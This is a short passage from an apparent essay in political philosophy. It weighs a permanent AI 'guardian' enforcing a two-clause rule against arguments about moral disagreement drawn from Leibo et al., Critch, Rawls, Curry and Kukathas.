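In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They treat disagreement as normal and want AI systems to help manage it. Their principles are to fit behaviour to its context, let communities adapt systems to their own norms, keep revising those norms, and divide authority among several centres. Archipelago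 does well on local adaptation, but any guardian that nobody can defy concentrates final authority in one place, and a permanent one also prevents further revision.

Critch predicts convergence only on a few norms of coordination, not on a whole ethics, so their doubts don't refute him. They are a reason to keep the guardian's fixed rules few and let people amend the others. Rawls gives another reason for caution. He thinks an agreement is secure against shifts in the balance of power only if each person supports it for their own moral reasons, and not just because of that balance. Under a guardian, the balance can't shift, so peace would last whether or not anyone believed in the rule. Those who benefited from the rule would then have little reason to keep trying to persuade the rest.

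It is also doubtful that the two-clause rule captures the moral view most people share. Curry and colleagues found approval of helping one's group as widely as respect for property. Kukathas and his critics, all liberals, disagree about what the right to leave requires. Ana and the elders could probably agree more easily that somebody must pull a drowning child out of a pond than that Ana may leave.
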